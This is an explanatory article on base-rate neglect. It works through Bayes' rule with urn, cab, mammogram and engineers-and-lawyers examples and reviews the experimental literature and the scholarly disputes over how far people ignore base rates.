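# Base-Rate Neglect: Do People Update Their Beliefs on Likelihoods Alone?

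## Base rates, likelihoods and Bayes' rule

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is when judging how probable it is. For example, a doctor who sees a positive test for a rare disease may conclude that the patient probably has it, even when most positive results come from healthy people because they are so much more numerous. Psychologists and economists have studied this tendency since the early 1970s, mostly by giving people short numerical problems and comparing their answers with Bayes' rule, the theorem that specifies how far evidence should shift a belief. The finding that people often underweight base rates is well established, but researchers still dispute how much they do so, in which problems and why. They also dispute the stronger claim that people ignore base rates altogether. These disputes are hard to settle partly because quite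 different mistakes can lead to the same wrong number.

### The terms and the rule

A base rate is how common a property is in the population from which a case comes. If 1% of the women who attend a screening clinic have breast cancer, the base rate of breast cancer there is 1%. A prior is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before considering the evidence. A posterior, written P(H|E), is the probability of the hypothesis H given the evidence E. In most textbook problems, the base rate is meant to serve as the prior.

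The likelihood, P(E|H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. In everyday English "the likelihood of H" means the probability of H, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the statisticians' usage unfortunate but by now unavoidable. The entry uses American mortality figures for 2000 to show how much P(E|H) can differ from P(H|E), the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Of the people who died that year, 57% were 75 or older, but only about 8% of the people who were 75 or older died.

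An example with two urns illustrates the arithmetic. In urn A, 80% of the balls are red and the rest are blue, while in urn B, 40% are red. An experimenter picks an urn, with a 20% chance of picking A, then draws a ball from it at random and shows that the ball is red. How probable is it that the urn is A?

The prior for A is 0.2. The likelihood of a red ball is 0.8 under A and 0.4 under B. If we think of a red ball as a test that comes out positive for urn A, these two figures are its hit rate (how often the test is positive when the condition is present) and its false-alarm rate (how often it is positive when the condition is absent). Bayes' rule combines the three numbers:

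P(A|red) = P(red|A) P(A) / [P(red|A) P(A) + P(red|B) P(B)]

= (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.48 = 33%

Urn A has a higher proportion of red balls than urn B, but the experimenter picks B four times as often, so two thirds of the red balls drawn come from B.

The same rule has a form in odds, which suits the study of base-rate neglect better. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival. Bayes' rule then becomes a single multiplication:

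posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under the other, and it measures the strength of the evidence. Here the prior odds of A are 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4, or 2. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 1/2, which is again a probability of 33%. Because the prior odds reflect only how the experimenter chose the urn, and the likelihood ratio reflects only the evidence from the ball's colour, a researcher can ask how much weight a person gave to each.

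### Four answers to one question

Suppose four people see the red ball and reason in four ways.

| Judgement | Calculation | Probability of urn A |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | odds of 1/4 × 2 = 1/2 | 33% |
| Prior weight of one half | odds of √(1/4) × 2 = 1 | 50% |
| Likelihood-only judgement | odds of 2, with no prior | 67% |
| Hit-rate answer | the share of red balls in urn A | 80% |

The person who answers 50% has noticed that A was the less probable urn but treats odds of 1 to 4 as if they were 1 to 2. In *Base-Rate Neglect*, Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) formalize this by raising the prior to a power. A power of 1 gives Bayes' rule, a power of 0 gives complete neglect, and a power in between, such as the square root in the table (a power of one half), gives partial neglect.

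Someone who neglects the base rate completely answers 67%. They correctly judge that a red ball is twice as probable from urn A as from urn B, but ignore how likely each urn was to be chosen. Bayes' rule would give the same answer if the experimenter had chosen the urn by tossing a fair coin.

Someone who answers 80% has left out urn B as well as the base rate. They were asked for P(A|red) and gave P(red|A). If 79% of urn B's balls were red, a red ball would be almost no evidence of which urn it came from, and a likelihood-only judgement would fall to just over 50%, but the hit-rate answer would stay at 80%. When people judge both urns, likelihood-only judgements of A and B are 67% and 33%, which add up to 100% as probabilities should, whereas the inverse probabilities are 80% and 40%, which add up to 120%. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence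 analysts* describes an experiment in which people's totals did track those of the inverse probabilities. The paper also lists names for the error, including the inverse fallacy, the conversion error and the Fisherian algorithm. Clinical psychologists knew of it before any of these names existed. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen remarked in 1955 that their colleagues tended to equate the probability of a sign given a diagnosis with the probability of the diagnosis given the sign.

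The distinction matters when interpreting well-known results. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, applies it to a widely used mammogram problem with a base rate of 1%, a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 9.6%. Bayes' rule gives 7.8%. Leaving out the base rate gives 0.80/(0.80 + 0.096), or about 89%, while reporting the hit rate gives 80%. Most of the physicians given an early version of the problem answered between 70% and 80%, so their answers fit the hit rate better than strict base-rate neglect.

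Other problems do not allow this comparison. If urn B is 20% red, so that the urns mirror each other, the likelihood-only judgement is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%, which is also the hit rate. The two match whenever the test is wrong as often when the condition is present as when it is absent. The false-alarm rate is then one minus the hit rate, so the two rates add up to 1, and dividing the hit rate by their sum leaves it unchanged. In the cab problem, a witness identifies the colour of a taxi after an accident and is right 80% of the time for either colour, so the problem has this property. Many urn experiments have it too.

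Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, gave an urn problem and a cab problem with identical numbers to two groups of people recruited online. The prior was 25%, the evidence was 80% accurate in both directions, and the correct answer was 57%. In the urn version, answers clustered at 25%, 50% and 80%. In the cab version, many more people answered 80% or close to it. The researchers describe these people as anchoring on the likelihood. That description fits their answers, but a given person may have weighed 80 against 20 and forgotten the prior, or simply repeated the witness's accuracy.

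### Weighting the prior and the evidence

People can misjudge the evidence as well as the prior, and a description of their judgements needs room for both. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into a sum, and each term can then have a weight of its own:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Here a is the prior weight and b is the evidence weight. Under Bayes' rule both equal 1. Base-rate neglect is a prior weight below 1. An evidence weight below 1 means that the person updates less than the evidence warrants, which psychologists traditionally call conservatism. In 1980 the economist David Grether introduced the equation to analyse experiments. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, uses it to organize several decades of results, with d for the prior weight and c for the evidence weight. Benjamin treats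 the weights as describing how far answers depart from Bayes' rule, without assuming that a person's weights stay the same across problems.

In the weighted form, a person can both neglect the prior and be conservative, meaning that they underreact to evidence. The two can look like opposites because neglecting the prior seems to mean overreacting to evidence. A person who gives the prior full weight and the evidence a weight of one half would put urn A at 26%, which is too low. If the prior weight is also one half, the answer rises to 41%, which is too high, although this person underweights the evidence just as much. The ratio of the two weights is therefore not enough to describe how someone updates. The second person has the correct ratio but still gets the wrong answer, because both the prior and the evidence count for too little.

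The formula also shows how to isolate each weight. If the two hypotheses are equally probable at the start, the log prior odds are zero, so the prior weight has no effect and any error must come from how people use the evidence. If the evidence is equally probable under both hypotheses, the evidence weight has no effect.

A low prior weight pulls the prior towards even odds, so it does not always inflate confidence in the hypothesis that the evidence favours. Benjamin and colleagues point out that weak evidence for a hypothesis can even make a person less confident of it. Suppose urn B starts at 80%, odds of 4 to 1, and the experimenter then produces evidence for B with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A person with a prior weight of one half treats the 4 as a 2, multiplies by 1.5 and arrives at odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, down from 80%.

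The answer someone gets from likelihoods alone depends on how they divide up the possibilities, as Benjamin and colleagues also point out. If we replace urn B with two identical urns, each 40% red and each chosen two times in five, Bayes' rule still gives urn A a probability of 33%. But someone who ignores the prior will now give A a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4), or 50%, instead of the 67% they gave it when comparing two urns.

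Estimates of the weights can mislead in two ways. First, the formula can be fitted to the hit-rate answer, even though that answer does not come from weighing anything. An answer of 80% in the original urn problem corresponds to odds of 4, which a prior weight of zero and an evidence weight of 2 would produce. An analyst would then report strong overreaction to the evidence in a person who had only repeated a figure from the question. Second, averages can hide how individuals answered. If half of a group answers with the base rate, 20%, and the other half with the hit rate, 80%, the mean is 50%. A prior weight of one half predicts the same figure, though nobody in the group gave the prior partial weight. In the urn version that Bordalo and colleagues ran, the mean answer was 52%, close to the correct 57%, yet many of the answers were simply 25% or 80%, and very few people had combined the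 prior with the evidence.

### From conservatism to neglect

Research on these questions began with conservatism. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and his student Larry Phillips started to compare people's judgements with Bayes' rule, using urns of coloured balls or bags of poker chips. Benjamin repeats one of Edwards's illustrations, in which one urn is 70% red and the other 70% blue, each is equally likely to be chosen, and twelve draws yield eight red chips and four blue. Most people's intuitive answer is that the chance of the mostly red urn is about 70% or 80%, but the correct figure is 97%. A single red chip would justify an answer of 70%, whereas this sample provides as much evidence as four red chips. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, estimated that it takes two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as one should, an evidence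 weight between one half and one fifth. Edwards still thought that people followed the rule in an orderly way, though too slowly. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky disagreed, writing in 1972 that man as a judge of evidence "is not Bayesian at all". They argued that people judge probability by resemblance, a process in which base rates play no part. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, imagined a Rip van Winkle who had fallen asleep over an optimistic review of the 1960s and woke to find the field transformed. Experimenters had also moved from urns to short stories about people, taxis and diseases, until Grether returned to urns to test Kahneman and Tversky's idea on people who were paid for accuracy. By 1996 there was a reaction against this work, and Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that researchers had been "oversold"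 on the fallacy.

### When the base rate is not the prior

A base rate printed in a problem is not necessarily the reader's prior, because a prior reflects everything someone knows before the new evidence arrives. Mandel gives the example of a real woman with a positive mammogram who knows she has several characteristics that raise the risk of breast cancer. If she used the base rate for women her age as her prior, she would underestimate her chance of having cancer. A woman with fewer risk factors than average would overestimate hers. No table gives the rate for people exactly like either woman, so each has to choose an imperfect reference group and adjust its rate.

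A prior also doesn't have to begin as a population statistic. If the experimenter puts the red ball back and draws again from the same urn, the 33% that Bayes' rule gave after the first draw becomes the prior for the second, and another red ball raises the probability to 50%. McCauley (1996) concludes in *First things first* that, from a Bayesian point of view, base rates and evidence about the individual case differ only in which comes first. The model of Benjamin and colleagues accordingly applies the reduced weight to any prior, including one a person has built up from earlier evidence.

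A charge of neglect in an experiment therefore rests on an assumption about what people believed beforehand. Someone who reads that urn A has a 20% chance, but distrusts the procedure and privately considers the urns equally probable, should answer 67% by Bayes' rule. Someone who accepts the 20% and then forgets it gives the same answer. Such distrust may seem far-fetched with urns, but less so with doctors, witnesses and job descriptions, about which people have their own opinions. Mandel observes that participants in the standard problems do not give a probability before they see the evidence.

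## The engineers and lawyers experiment

To show that someone has neglected a base rate, an experimenter normally has to know how strong that person thought the evidence was, because strong enough evidence can justify almost any answer. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, avoided this problem by giving two groups the same evidence and different base rates. Their participants were paid volunteers recruited through a student newspaper at the University of Oregon. They read that psychologists had interviewed and tested 100 successful engineers and lawyers and had written a short description of each. One group of 85 was told that the 100 consisted of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other group of 86 was told that it consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, described as drawn at random from the 100, and estimated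 the probability that each man was an engineer. The instructions promised a bonus for estimates close to those of a panel of experts.

One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who takes no interest in politics and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Jack is meant to sound like an engineer. Another description was of Dick, who is 30, married without children, able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this description to give no clue to his profession. After the five descriptions, participants judged one more man from the same 100, about whom they knew nothing.

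### Why the strength of the evidence drops out

Let R be the likelihood ratio of a description: how much more often psychologists would write it about an engineer than about a lawyer. Nobody knows R for Jack, and participants may disagree about it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that Jack is an engineer are 7/3 × R for someone who read that there were 70 engineers, and 3/7 × R for someone who read that there were 30. Dividing one by the other gives

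(7/3 × R) / (3/7 × R) = (7/3)² = 49/9, or about 5.4

R cancels when we divide one group's odds by the other's. However strongly a person thinks Jack's hobbies suggest he is an engineer, their odds that he is one should be 5.4 times as high with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers as with the numbers reversed. So if people in the 30-engineer group judge that a description has a 50% chance of being an engineer's, which is odds of 1, people in the 70-engineer group should give odds of 5.4, or about 84%. The promise of a bonus for matching experts may have led participants to think the descriptions were more revealing than they were, but that would change R equally in both groups, so the test would still be valid.

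The test still assumes that the descriptions are about equally informative to the two groups and that both groups accept the stated numbers as their prior.

Without a description, participants gave the base rates, 70% in one group and 30% in the other. With a description, the base rates made little difference. Averaged over the five descriptions, participants estimated the probability that the person was an engineer at 50% in the 30-engineer group and 55% in the 70-engineer group. The difference was statistically significant, but for every description the median answers were closer to those expected under complete neglect than to those given by Bayes' rule. For Dick, the median was 50% in both groups. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people use base rates properly when they have no specific evidence but ignore them when they have worthless evidence.

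If we treat the averages of 50% and 55% as answers to a single description, the odds differ by a factor of 1.2 instead of 5.4, which corresponds to a prior weight of about 0.12. That is probably too low, because the averages include descriptions that people judged with near certainty, for which even a perfect Bayesian's answers would differ only slightly between the groups. For example, if the correct answer is 90% in one group, it is 98% in the other. Dick's description avoids this problem because people answered 50%, where the base rates should matter most, and the estimated weight there is zero. However, some participants may have written 50% to mean that they had no idea.

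### Similarity and likelihood

Kahneman and Tversky attributed the result to representativeness, meaning that people judge how probable it is that someone belongs to a category by how closely he resembles their idea of a typical member. The number of lawyers in the pile does not affect how much Jack resembles an engineer, so people ignore it when judging whether he is one.

Another study in the same paper measured resemblance separately. A psychologist had described a graduate student, Tom W., as intelligent but uncreative, orderly, fond of corny puns and science fiction, and not very sympathetic to other people. One group of 65 people ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each, and a second group of 69 estimated the percentage of graduate students in each field. Then 114 psychology graduate students ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them.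 Their average rankings correlated 0.97 with the similarity rankings and −0.65 with the estimated base rates. More than 95% of them thought Tom was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although the second group had estimated that 7% of graduate students were in computer science and 20% in humanities and education.

These students did not even trust the evidence. They had read that the psychologist relied on projective tests, which interpret a person's responses to ambiguous material, and they expected predictions from such tests to pick the right field only 23% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky (1972) report in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, a longer account of the research, that they then told the students Tom was in fact training to teach handicapped children and asked for an explanation. Only 24% mentioned that the description might have been wrong.

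The likelihood in Tom's case is the proportion of computer science students whom a psychologist would describe in this way. It depends on how varied those students are and how reliable the tests are, while Tom's similarity to a typical student depends on neither. Suppose that 30% of computer science students and 5% of students in humanities and education really have Tom's personality. An accurate description then has a likelihood ratio of 6, and with prior odds of 7 to 20, computer science is about twice as probable as humanities and education. But suppose half of all descriptions are worthless, and one in ten of those reads like Tom's whoever the student is. The likelihoods become 20% and 7.5%, the ratio falls to 2.7, and humanities and education becomes slightly more probable, even though Tom resembles a computer scientist just as much as before.

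Kahneman and Tversky varied reliability by giving two new groups the same five descriptions of schoolboys who had since become graduate students. They told one group that people like the participants predicted the boys' fields correctly 55% of the time, and the other group 27%. The participants who expected less accuracy were less confident, putting the chance that their first choice was right at 56% instead of 70%. Yet their rankings followed the base rates hardly more closely, with an average correlation of 0.16 against 0.13 in the other group. For a student called Don, about whom they knew nothing, the correlation was 0.74.

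This is good evidence of neglect, since people should have moved back towards the common fields when the evidence was less reliable. It is weaker evidence that they were judging similarity. Someone who ranked the fields by likelihood alone would also have kept the same order, because unreliable tests bring the likelihoods closer together without reordering them. The 50% judgement for Dick is equally ambiguous, because people could have reached it either by finding him no more like an engineer than a lawyer or by using likelihoods alone, if his description had a likelihood ratio of 1.

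Sablé-Meyer, Guerrini and Mascarenhas make a related objection in *Reasoning with alternatives as Bayesian confirmation*, that the 1973 design could not distinguish judgements of similarity from judgements of how far the evidence supports each hypothesis. They asked one set of people to estimate the relevant frequencies for pairs of real professions and one-sentence descriptions, then gave the problems to others. Likelihoods and posteriors together predicted the answers better than posteriors alone, so likelihoods influenced the answers more than Bayes' rule allows. The researchers found a similar pattern with objects of two shapes and two colours, for which people have no stereotypes. The results suggest that people give likelihoods too much weight but don't rely on them alone, since the researchers also found their participants more rational than those in earlier studies.

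### When participants draw the descriptions themselves

The stated base rates are the right prior only if someone really drew the descriptions at random. Participants in the 1973 experiment had to take this on trust, but the experimenters had actually written the descriptions to fit a stereotype or to fit none. A participant who suspected this had some reason to disregard the base rates. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, therefore compared people who only read about a random draw with people who drew the descriptions themselves.

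They recruited 97 students at the University of Constance and used the descriptions of Jack and Dick, plus four of real engineers and lawyers written by close friends. About half the students read the original instructions. Each of the others saw ten sheets of paper, three marked E for engineer and seven marked L for lawyer, or the reverse. The experimenter folded the sheets and shook them in an urn, and the student drew one and read the description on it. The draw was staged, since all ten sheets in an urn carried the same description, but the students had no way of noticing. The table gives the students' average judgements of the probability that the man was an engineer.

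| Description | Read about the draw, 30% engineers | Read about the draw, 70% engineers | Made the draw, 30% engineers | Made the draw, 70% engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 71% | 81% | 64% | 80% |
| Dick | 60% | 61% | 56% | 73% |
| Average of all six | 47% | 57% | 44% | 61% |
| No description | 28% | 69% | 29% | 70% |

Students who only read about the draw again neglected the base rate for Dick, to almost exactly the same degree. Among those who made the draw, the gap between the two groups grew from 1 percentage point to 18. Across all six descriptions, the gap grew from about 10 points to 17, compared with 27 or 28 under Bayes' rule. If we treat each pair of averages as two answers from one person, the prior weight rises from about a quarter to just under half.

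Gigerenzer and colleagues accurately describe the judgements after a draw as closer to Bayes' rule than to neglect. They also report that judgements still departed significantly from Bayes' rule for only one of the six descriptions, compared with five when students merely read about the draw. That comparison deserves less weight because each group had only 24 or 25 students, and a test with so few can easily miss a departure of ten points.

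Even the students who only read about the draw showed twice the effect of base rates that Kahneman and Tversky had found. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute this to the real descriptions, which were less stereotyped. In their example, if a description fits 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers, swapping the base rates should move the answer by 37 points, from 43% to 80%. If it fits 95% of engineers and 3% of lawyers, the answer should move by less than 6 points, from 93% to 99%. Base rates therefore have little effect on the answer when a description is strongly typical, even among people who use them.

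This explanation cannot account for the responses to Dick, whose description fits no stereotype. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that the order of the descriptions mattered. Other researchers had found that base rates did affect judgements of Dick when people read his description alone or with one other, and the Constance students who read about Dick first also seemed to use the base rates. Perhaps reading several vivid descriptions first leads people to keep looking for clues in personality even when there are none. However, only four students in each condition read about Dick first, and the pattern was not statistically significant.

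The students described their reasoning in very different ways. Of those who had read about the draw, 26% said they had judged by similarity alone, and 42% said they had used the base rates only when similarity left them undecided. After making a draw, 14% reported using similarity alone, while the share who reported using base rates as a tie-breaker hardly changed. Their answers were consistent with these reports. Students who said they had relied only on base rates averaged 70% and 30% in the two groups, and those who said they had relied only on similarity averaged 54% and 46%. An average prior weight of a half or a quarter therefore describes few individual students.

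### Football results and the 1996 reply

Gigerenzer and colleagues then looked for a problem in which people already revise probabilities in everyday life, and chose football. In a typical question, participants read that a team in the German Bundesliga had won 10 of its 34 games in a season, and that it was a goal ahead at half-time in one randomly selected game. They then judged the probability that this game was one of the 10 wins. The base rate was the team's number of wins, which was 7, 10, 15 or 19, and at half-time the team was a goal ahead, level or a goal behind.

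As with the engineers, varying the base rate shows how much weight people give it, even if no one knows how strong the evidence from a half-time lead is. The median answers of 48 students who saw every combination closely matched Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 2 for a lead, 1 for a draw and 1/2 for a deficit. For the team with 10 wins, that means 45% if it is ahead, 29% if it is level and 17% if it is behind. No student ignored the base rates. The result did not depend on seeing several base rates, because 144 other students who each saw only one also used it, though they treated a one-goal deficit as somewhat weaker evidence.

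The students were worse at judging football. In the 306 games of the 1985/86 season, a one-goal lead at half-time was 3.1 times as common in games a team won as in games it did not, and a one-goal deficit was 4.4 times as common in games it did not win. Relative to those figures, the first group's evidence weight was about 0.6 for a lead and about 0.5 for a deficit. This group gave the prior full weight but underrated the evidence, which is the conservatism that Edwards described in the 1960s.

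The football study shows that people do not always ignore base rates when they have specific evidence. It is weaker evidence against the account Kahneman and Tversky published in 1973. They suggested that people would use base rates when the outcomes are points on a scale rather than distinct types, as when judging whether a student will win a fellowship. Winning a football match is more like winning a fellowship than like being an engineer. A team's record is also evidence of how good the team is, whereas the number of engineers in a pile of descriptions is not evidence of Jack's character.

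Kahneman and Tversky answered Gigerenzer's criticisms in 1996, in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*. They objected that he had refuted an exaggerated version of their view, since they had never held that people disregard base rates in all circumstances. Their original paper contains support for both sides. In it they reported a small effect of the base rates and expected extreme base rates to have some influence even against a clear stereotype, but they also wrote that people "largely ignored" the base rates and that the students who judged Tom W. had "no regard for prior probabilities". In the 1988 figures, drawing the descriptions reduced neglect but did not eliminate it, which is consistent with the claim that people underweight base rates but not with the claim that they discard them.

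So much rests on a few groups of students that a large modern replication would help. Chan and Feldman (2024), in *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, propose to repeat all seven studies from the 1973 paper, keeping the engineers and lawyers problem close to its original form. Their project is a registered report, which means reviewers assess the methods before data collection. According to the *Reply to 3rd RNR decision letter reviews #609*, they aim for 800 participants, more than three times the original samples. The 2024 version uses simulated numbers in place of results, so it is not yet evidence for or against the effect.

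### Extreme base rates and the sense of conflict

Psychologists have since used much more lopsided base rates. In a typical problem, a study includes 995 nurses and 5 doctors, and one randomly chosen participant, Paul, lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb, is well spoken and invests a lot of time in his career. The prior odds are 199 to 1 that Paul is a nurse. He is more likely to be a doctor only if the description is over 199 times as common among doctors as among nurses. Many people still answer that he is probably a doctor.

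Researchers can use these problems to test whether such people overlooked the base rate or noticed it and set it aside. In 2008 Wim De Neys and Tamara Glumicic compared problems like Paul's with others in which the description and the base rate favour the same answer. People took longer over the conflicting problems, even when they gave the stereotypical answer, and remembered the base rates better afterwards. In *The effortless nature of conflict detection during thinking*, Franssens and De Neys added a second task that occupied people's memory. People then followed the base rate less often but recalled it just as well, which suggests that noticing the conflict takes little effort. In *Fast and slow thinking*, Bago, Frey and colleagues recorded brain activity and found that it differed between conflicting and non-conflicting problems too early for slow deliberation to plausibly explain the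 difference.

People can notice a base rate without combining it with the description. At the University of Saskatchewan, 62 volunteers gave a first, intuitive answer to such problems and then a considered one. All of them read the descriptions, but only half saw the base rates. The base rates influenced even the first answers, without making them slower. But where the base rate and the description conflicted, most answers were above 90% or below 10%, and three quarters of the volunteers who saw the base rates gave at least one answer at each extreme. They seem to have chosen which information to believe on each problem. When they reconsidered, they were about as likely to move towards the stereotype as towards the base rate.

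A ratio of 995 to 5 is also easy to notice. Researchers at the University of Waterloo varied the base rates and found that people who gave stereotypical answers slowed down when the base rates conflicted with the stereotype, but only if the base rates were extreme. The participants who read about 30 engineers and 70 lawyers may therefore not have noticed any conflict.

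## The cab problem: when a base rate seems relevant

Representativeness cannot explain all base-rate neglect, because people also neglect base rates in problems with no personality sketch or stereotype. The best known of these is the cab problem, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1972. A cab is in a hit-and-run accident at night. The city has two cab companies, Green, with 85% of the cabs, and Blue, with 15%. A witness says the cab was Blue. When the court tests the witness at night, he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. What is the probability that the cab was Blue?

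If 15% is the prior, the odds that the cab was Blue start at 15 to 85. The witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, so

posterior odds = 15/85 × 4 = 12/17, a probability of 41%

The cab was therefore probably Green, even though the witness said it was Blue. If every cab in the city drove past him, he would correctly call 12% of them Blue (80% of 15%), but he would also call 17% of them Blue by mistake (20% of 85%).

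### How people answer

*The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977), the technical report behind her influential 1980 article of the same name, describes the answers to this problem and about 45 others. About 1,500 people took part, most of them applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who answered during their entrance exams and so had a reason to try. Of the 52 who answered the cab problem, 36% gave exactly 80%, which was also the median. Only about 10% came roughly close to 41%. Just over half therefore gave some other answer, so the median alone doesn't show how much the answers varied.

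Bar-Hillel and other researchers tested many versions of the cab problem. They swapped the colours, described the witness before giving the fleet shares, asked for the probability that the witness was wrong, and varied both the base rate and the witness's accuracy. The most common answer, 80% in the original problem, matched the witness's accuracy in every version, and in some versions up to 70% of people gave it.

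People who answer 80% to the cab problem could be judging on likelihoods alone or repeating the witness's hit rate. Another of Bar-Hillel's problems separates the two. Participants read that among adults aged 25 to 35, 80% are married and 20% are single, and that the percentage of suicides is three times larger among single people. They then estimated how many of 100 suicides in this age group were single. By Bayes' rule, the base-rate odds of 1 to 4 are multiplied by 3, which gives odds of 3 to 4, or about 43 people. A likelihood-only judgement gives 75, and the problem contains no hit rate that participants could repeat. Of 37 participants, 43% answered 75, and only six answered between 30 and 50.

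Some of the 14 versions of this problem stated actual rates, with suicide accounting for 15% of deaths among single people and 5% among married people. The hit-rate answer would then have been 15, but 75 remained the most common answer. Participants who gave it had evidently compared the rates in the two groups and ignored the groups' sizes. Bar-Hillel thought it unlikely that people had misread the problem as saying there were three times as many suicides among single people, which would make 75 correct, because they answered in much the same way when they saw the rates themselves.

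### Relevance

One possible explanation for the neglect is that people cannot combine two uncertain pieces of information. To test this, Bar-Hillel added a second witness who was right 70% of the time. When the first witness said Blue and the second said Green, 14 of 27 people answered 55%, halfway between the 80% and 30% chances of Blue that the two reports imply separately. When both said Blue, 24 of 29 people answered 75%. The participants had used both reports but ignored the fleet shares. They had also combined the reports badly, because two independent witnesses who agree should make a person more confident than either one alone. When both say Blue, the answer would be 90% without the base rate, and it is 62% with it.

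Bar-Hillel concluded that people leave out a base rate because they think it is irrelevant. In her account, people rank pieces of information by how relevant they seem, base their judgment on the most relevant, and combine two only if they seem equally relevant. She cites an experiment in which Don Lyon and Paul Slovic offered people a choice of arguments that only the base rate mattered, that only the witness mattered, or that both did. Half chose the witness alone, even though the correct argument, that both mattered, had drawn their attention to the base rate.

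According to Bar-Hillel, information tends to seem relevant when it concerns the particular case, as a witness's report does, or when it appears to be causally connected with the outcome. Being single might contribute to a suicide, for example, but the number of single people in the population does not make any one of them more likely to die by suicide.

If this is right, making the two pieces of information seem equally relevant should reduce neglect. Bar-Hillel tested this in two ways. In the intercom problem, the fleet shares stay the same, but instead of an eyewitness to the colour, there is an injured pedestrian who remembers hearing an intercom, which 80% of Blue cabs and 20% of Green cabs have. The likelihood ratio is still 4, but the evidence now seems as impersonal as the fleet shares. In the motor problem, she made the base rate more relevant instead. One of two motors in a pumping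 station has caused 85% of past breakdowns and the other 15%. A device that is right 80% of the time indicates that the more reliable motor caused the current breakdown.

| Problem | Correct answer | Median answer | Most common answer | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cab | 41% | 80% | 80% | 36% |
| Suicide | 43% | 75% | 75% | 43% |
| Intercom | 41% | 48% | 30% | 14% |
| Motor | 41% | 40% | 15% | 15% |

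The median answers to the intercom and motor problems were close to the correct answer, but individual answers were widely scattered. Bar-Hillel thinks it is more accurate to say that neither piece of information dominated in these problems than that people had a settled way of combining the two. Across seven problems of these two kinds, the medians varied between 38% and 75%, and 80% was still the most common answer overall. Making a base rate seem relevant therefore stops many people from ignoring it, but they don't reliably give it the right weight.

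People can also use an uninformative statistic because it seems relevant. In another problem, 80% of adults say that they dream and 20% say that they never do, and in close to 70% of couples the husband and wife give the same answer. People were asked how likely it is that Mrs X's husband never dreams, given that she never does. If people married regardless of dreaming, 68% of couples would still match (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so Mrs X's answer is almost no help in predicting her husband's, and the probability is about 20%. The median and the most common answer were both 70%. The share of adults who never dream and the share of couples who match are both population statistics, but people seem to have read the second as showing that dreamers marry dreamers.

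Bar-Hillel never asked her participants how relevant they found each piece of information, which weakens the account. She relied on readers' intuitions about what would seem relevant, and acknowledged that she had no theory of relevance.

### Causal base rates

Tversky and Kahneman put more emphasis on causes. In their version of the cab problem, the companies are about the same size, but Green cabs are involved in 85% of the city's cab accidents and Blue cabs in 15%. Bayes' rule still gives 41%. A reader can now imagine that Green's drivers are careless, which would help to cause this accident, whereas the number of cabs a company has is no evidence of how its drivers drive. Bordalo and colleagues note that people overreact to the witness substantially less in this version. The effect may not be equally reliable across problems, since the psychologist Steven Sloman later failed to replicate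 it with one of Tversky and Kahneman's items.

In 2007 Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a different role for causes. They argued that people first work out what causes what in a statistical problem, then attach the numbers to those causes, and then calculate. The standard mammogram problem makes this difficult. Cancer explains why some women test positive, but nothing in the problem explains why healthy women do, so people do not know what to do with the false-positive rate. Krynski and Tenenbaum therefore told some participants that a benign cyst can also cause a positive mammogram.

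McNair and Feeney (2014) summarize the results in *When does information about causal structure improve statistical reasoning?* In the first experiment, about 25% of people solved the standard problem and about 45% solved the version with cysts. The second experiment used more complicated numbers. In both versions, 1% of women had cancer and 80% of those tested positive. The standard version gave a false-alarm rate of 15%. In the causal version, 30% of women had cysts and half of those tested positive, which is also 15%. The correct answer in both is about 5%. Roughly 15% of people solved the standard version and 45% solved the causal one. In both experiments, about 30% of answers to the standard version suggested base-rate neglect, compared with fewer than 10% of answers to the causal version.

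These effects are large, and Krynski and Tenenbaum obtained them without making the base rate of cancer seem any more causal. However, the two versions in the second experiment differed in more than the cause. McNair and Feeney point out that participants in the causal version received four numbers, including a base rate for cysts, while the others received three and had to work out how many women did not have cancer. The two versions also have the same answer only because cancer is rare. If 20% of women had cancer, counting positive tests from cancer and from cysts would give 0.16/(0.16 + 0.15), or 52%. Applying the 15% false-alarm rate only to the women without cancer would give 0.16/(0.16 + 0.12), or 57%.

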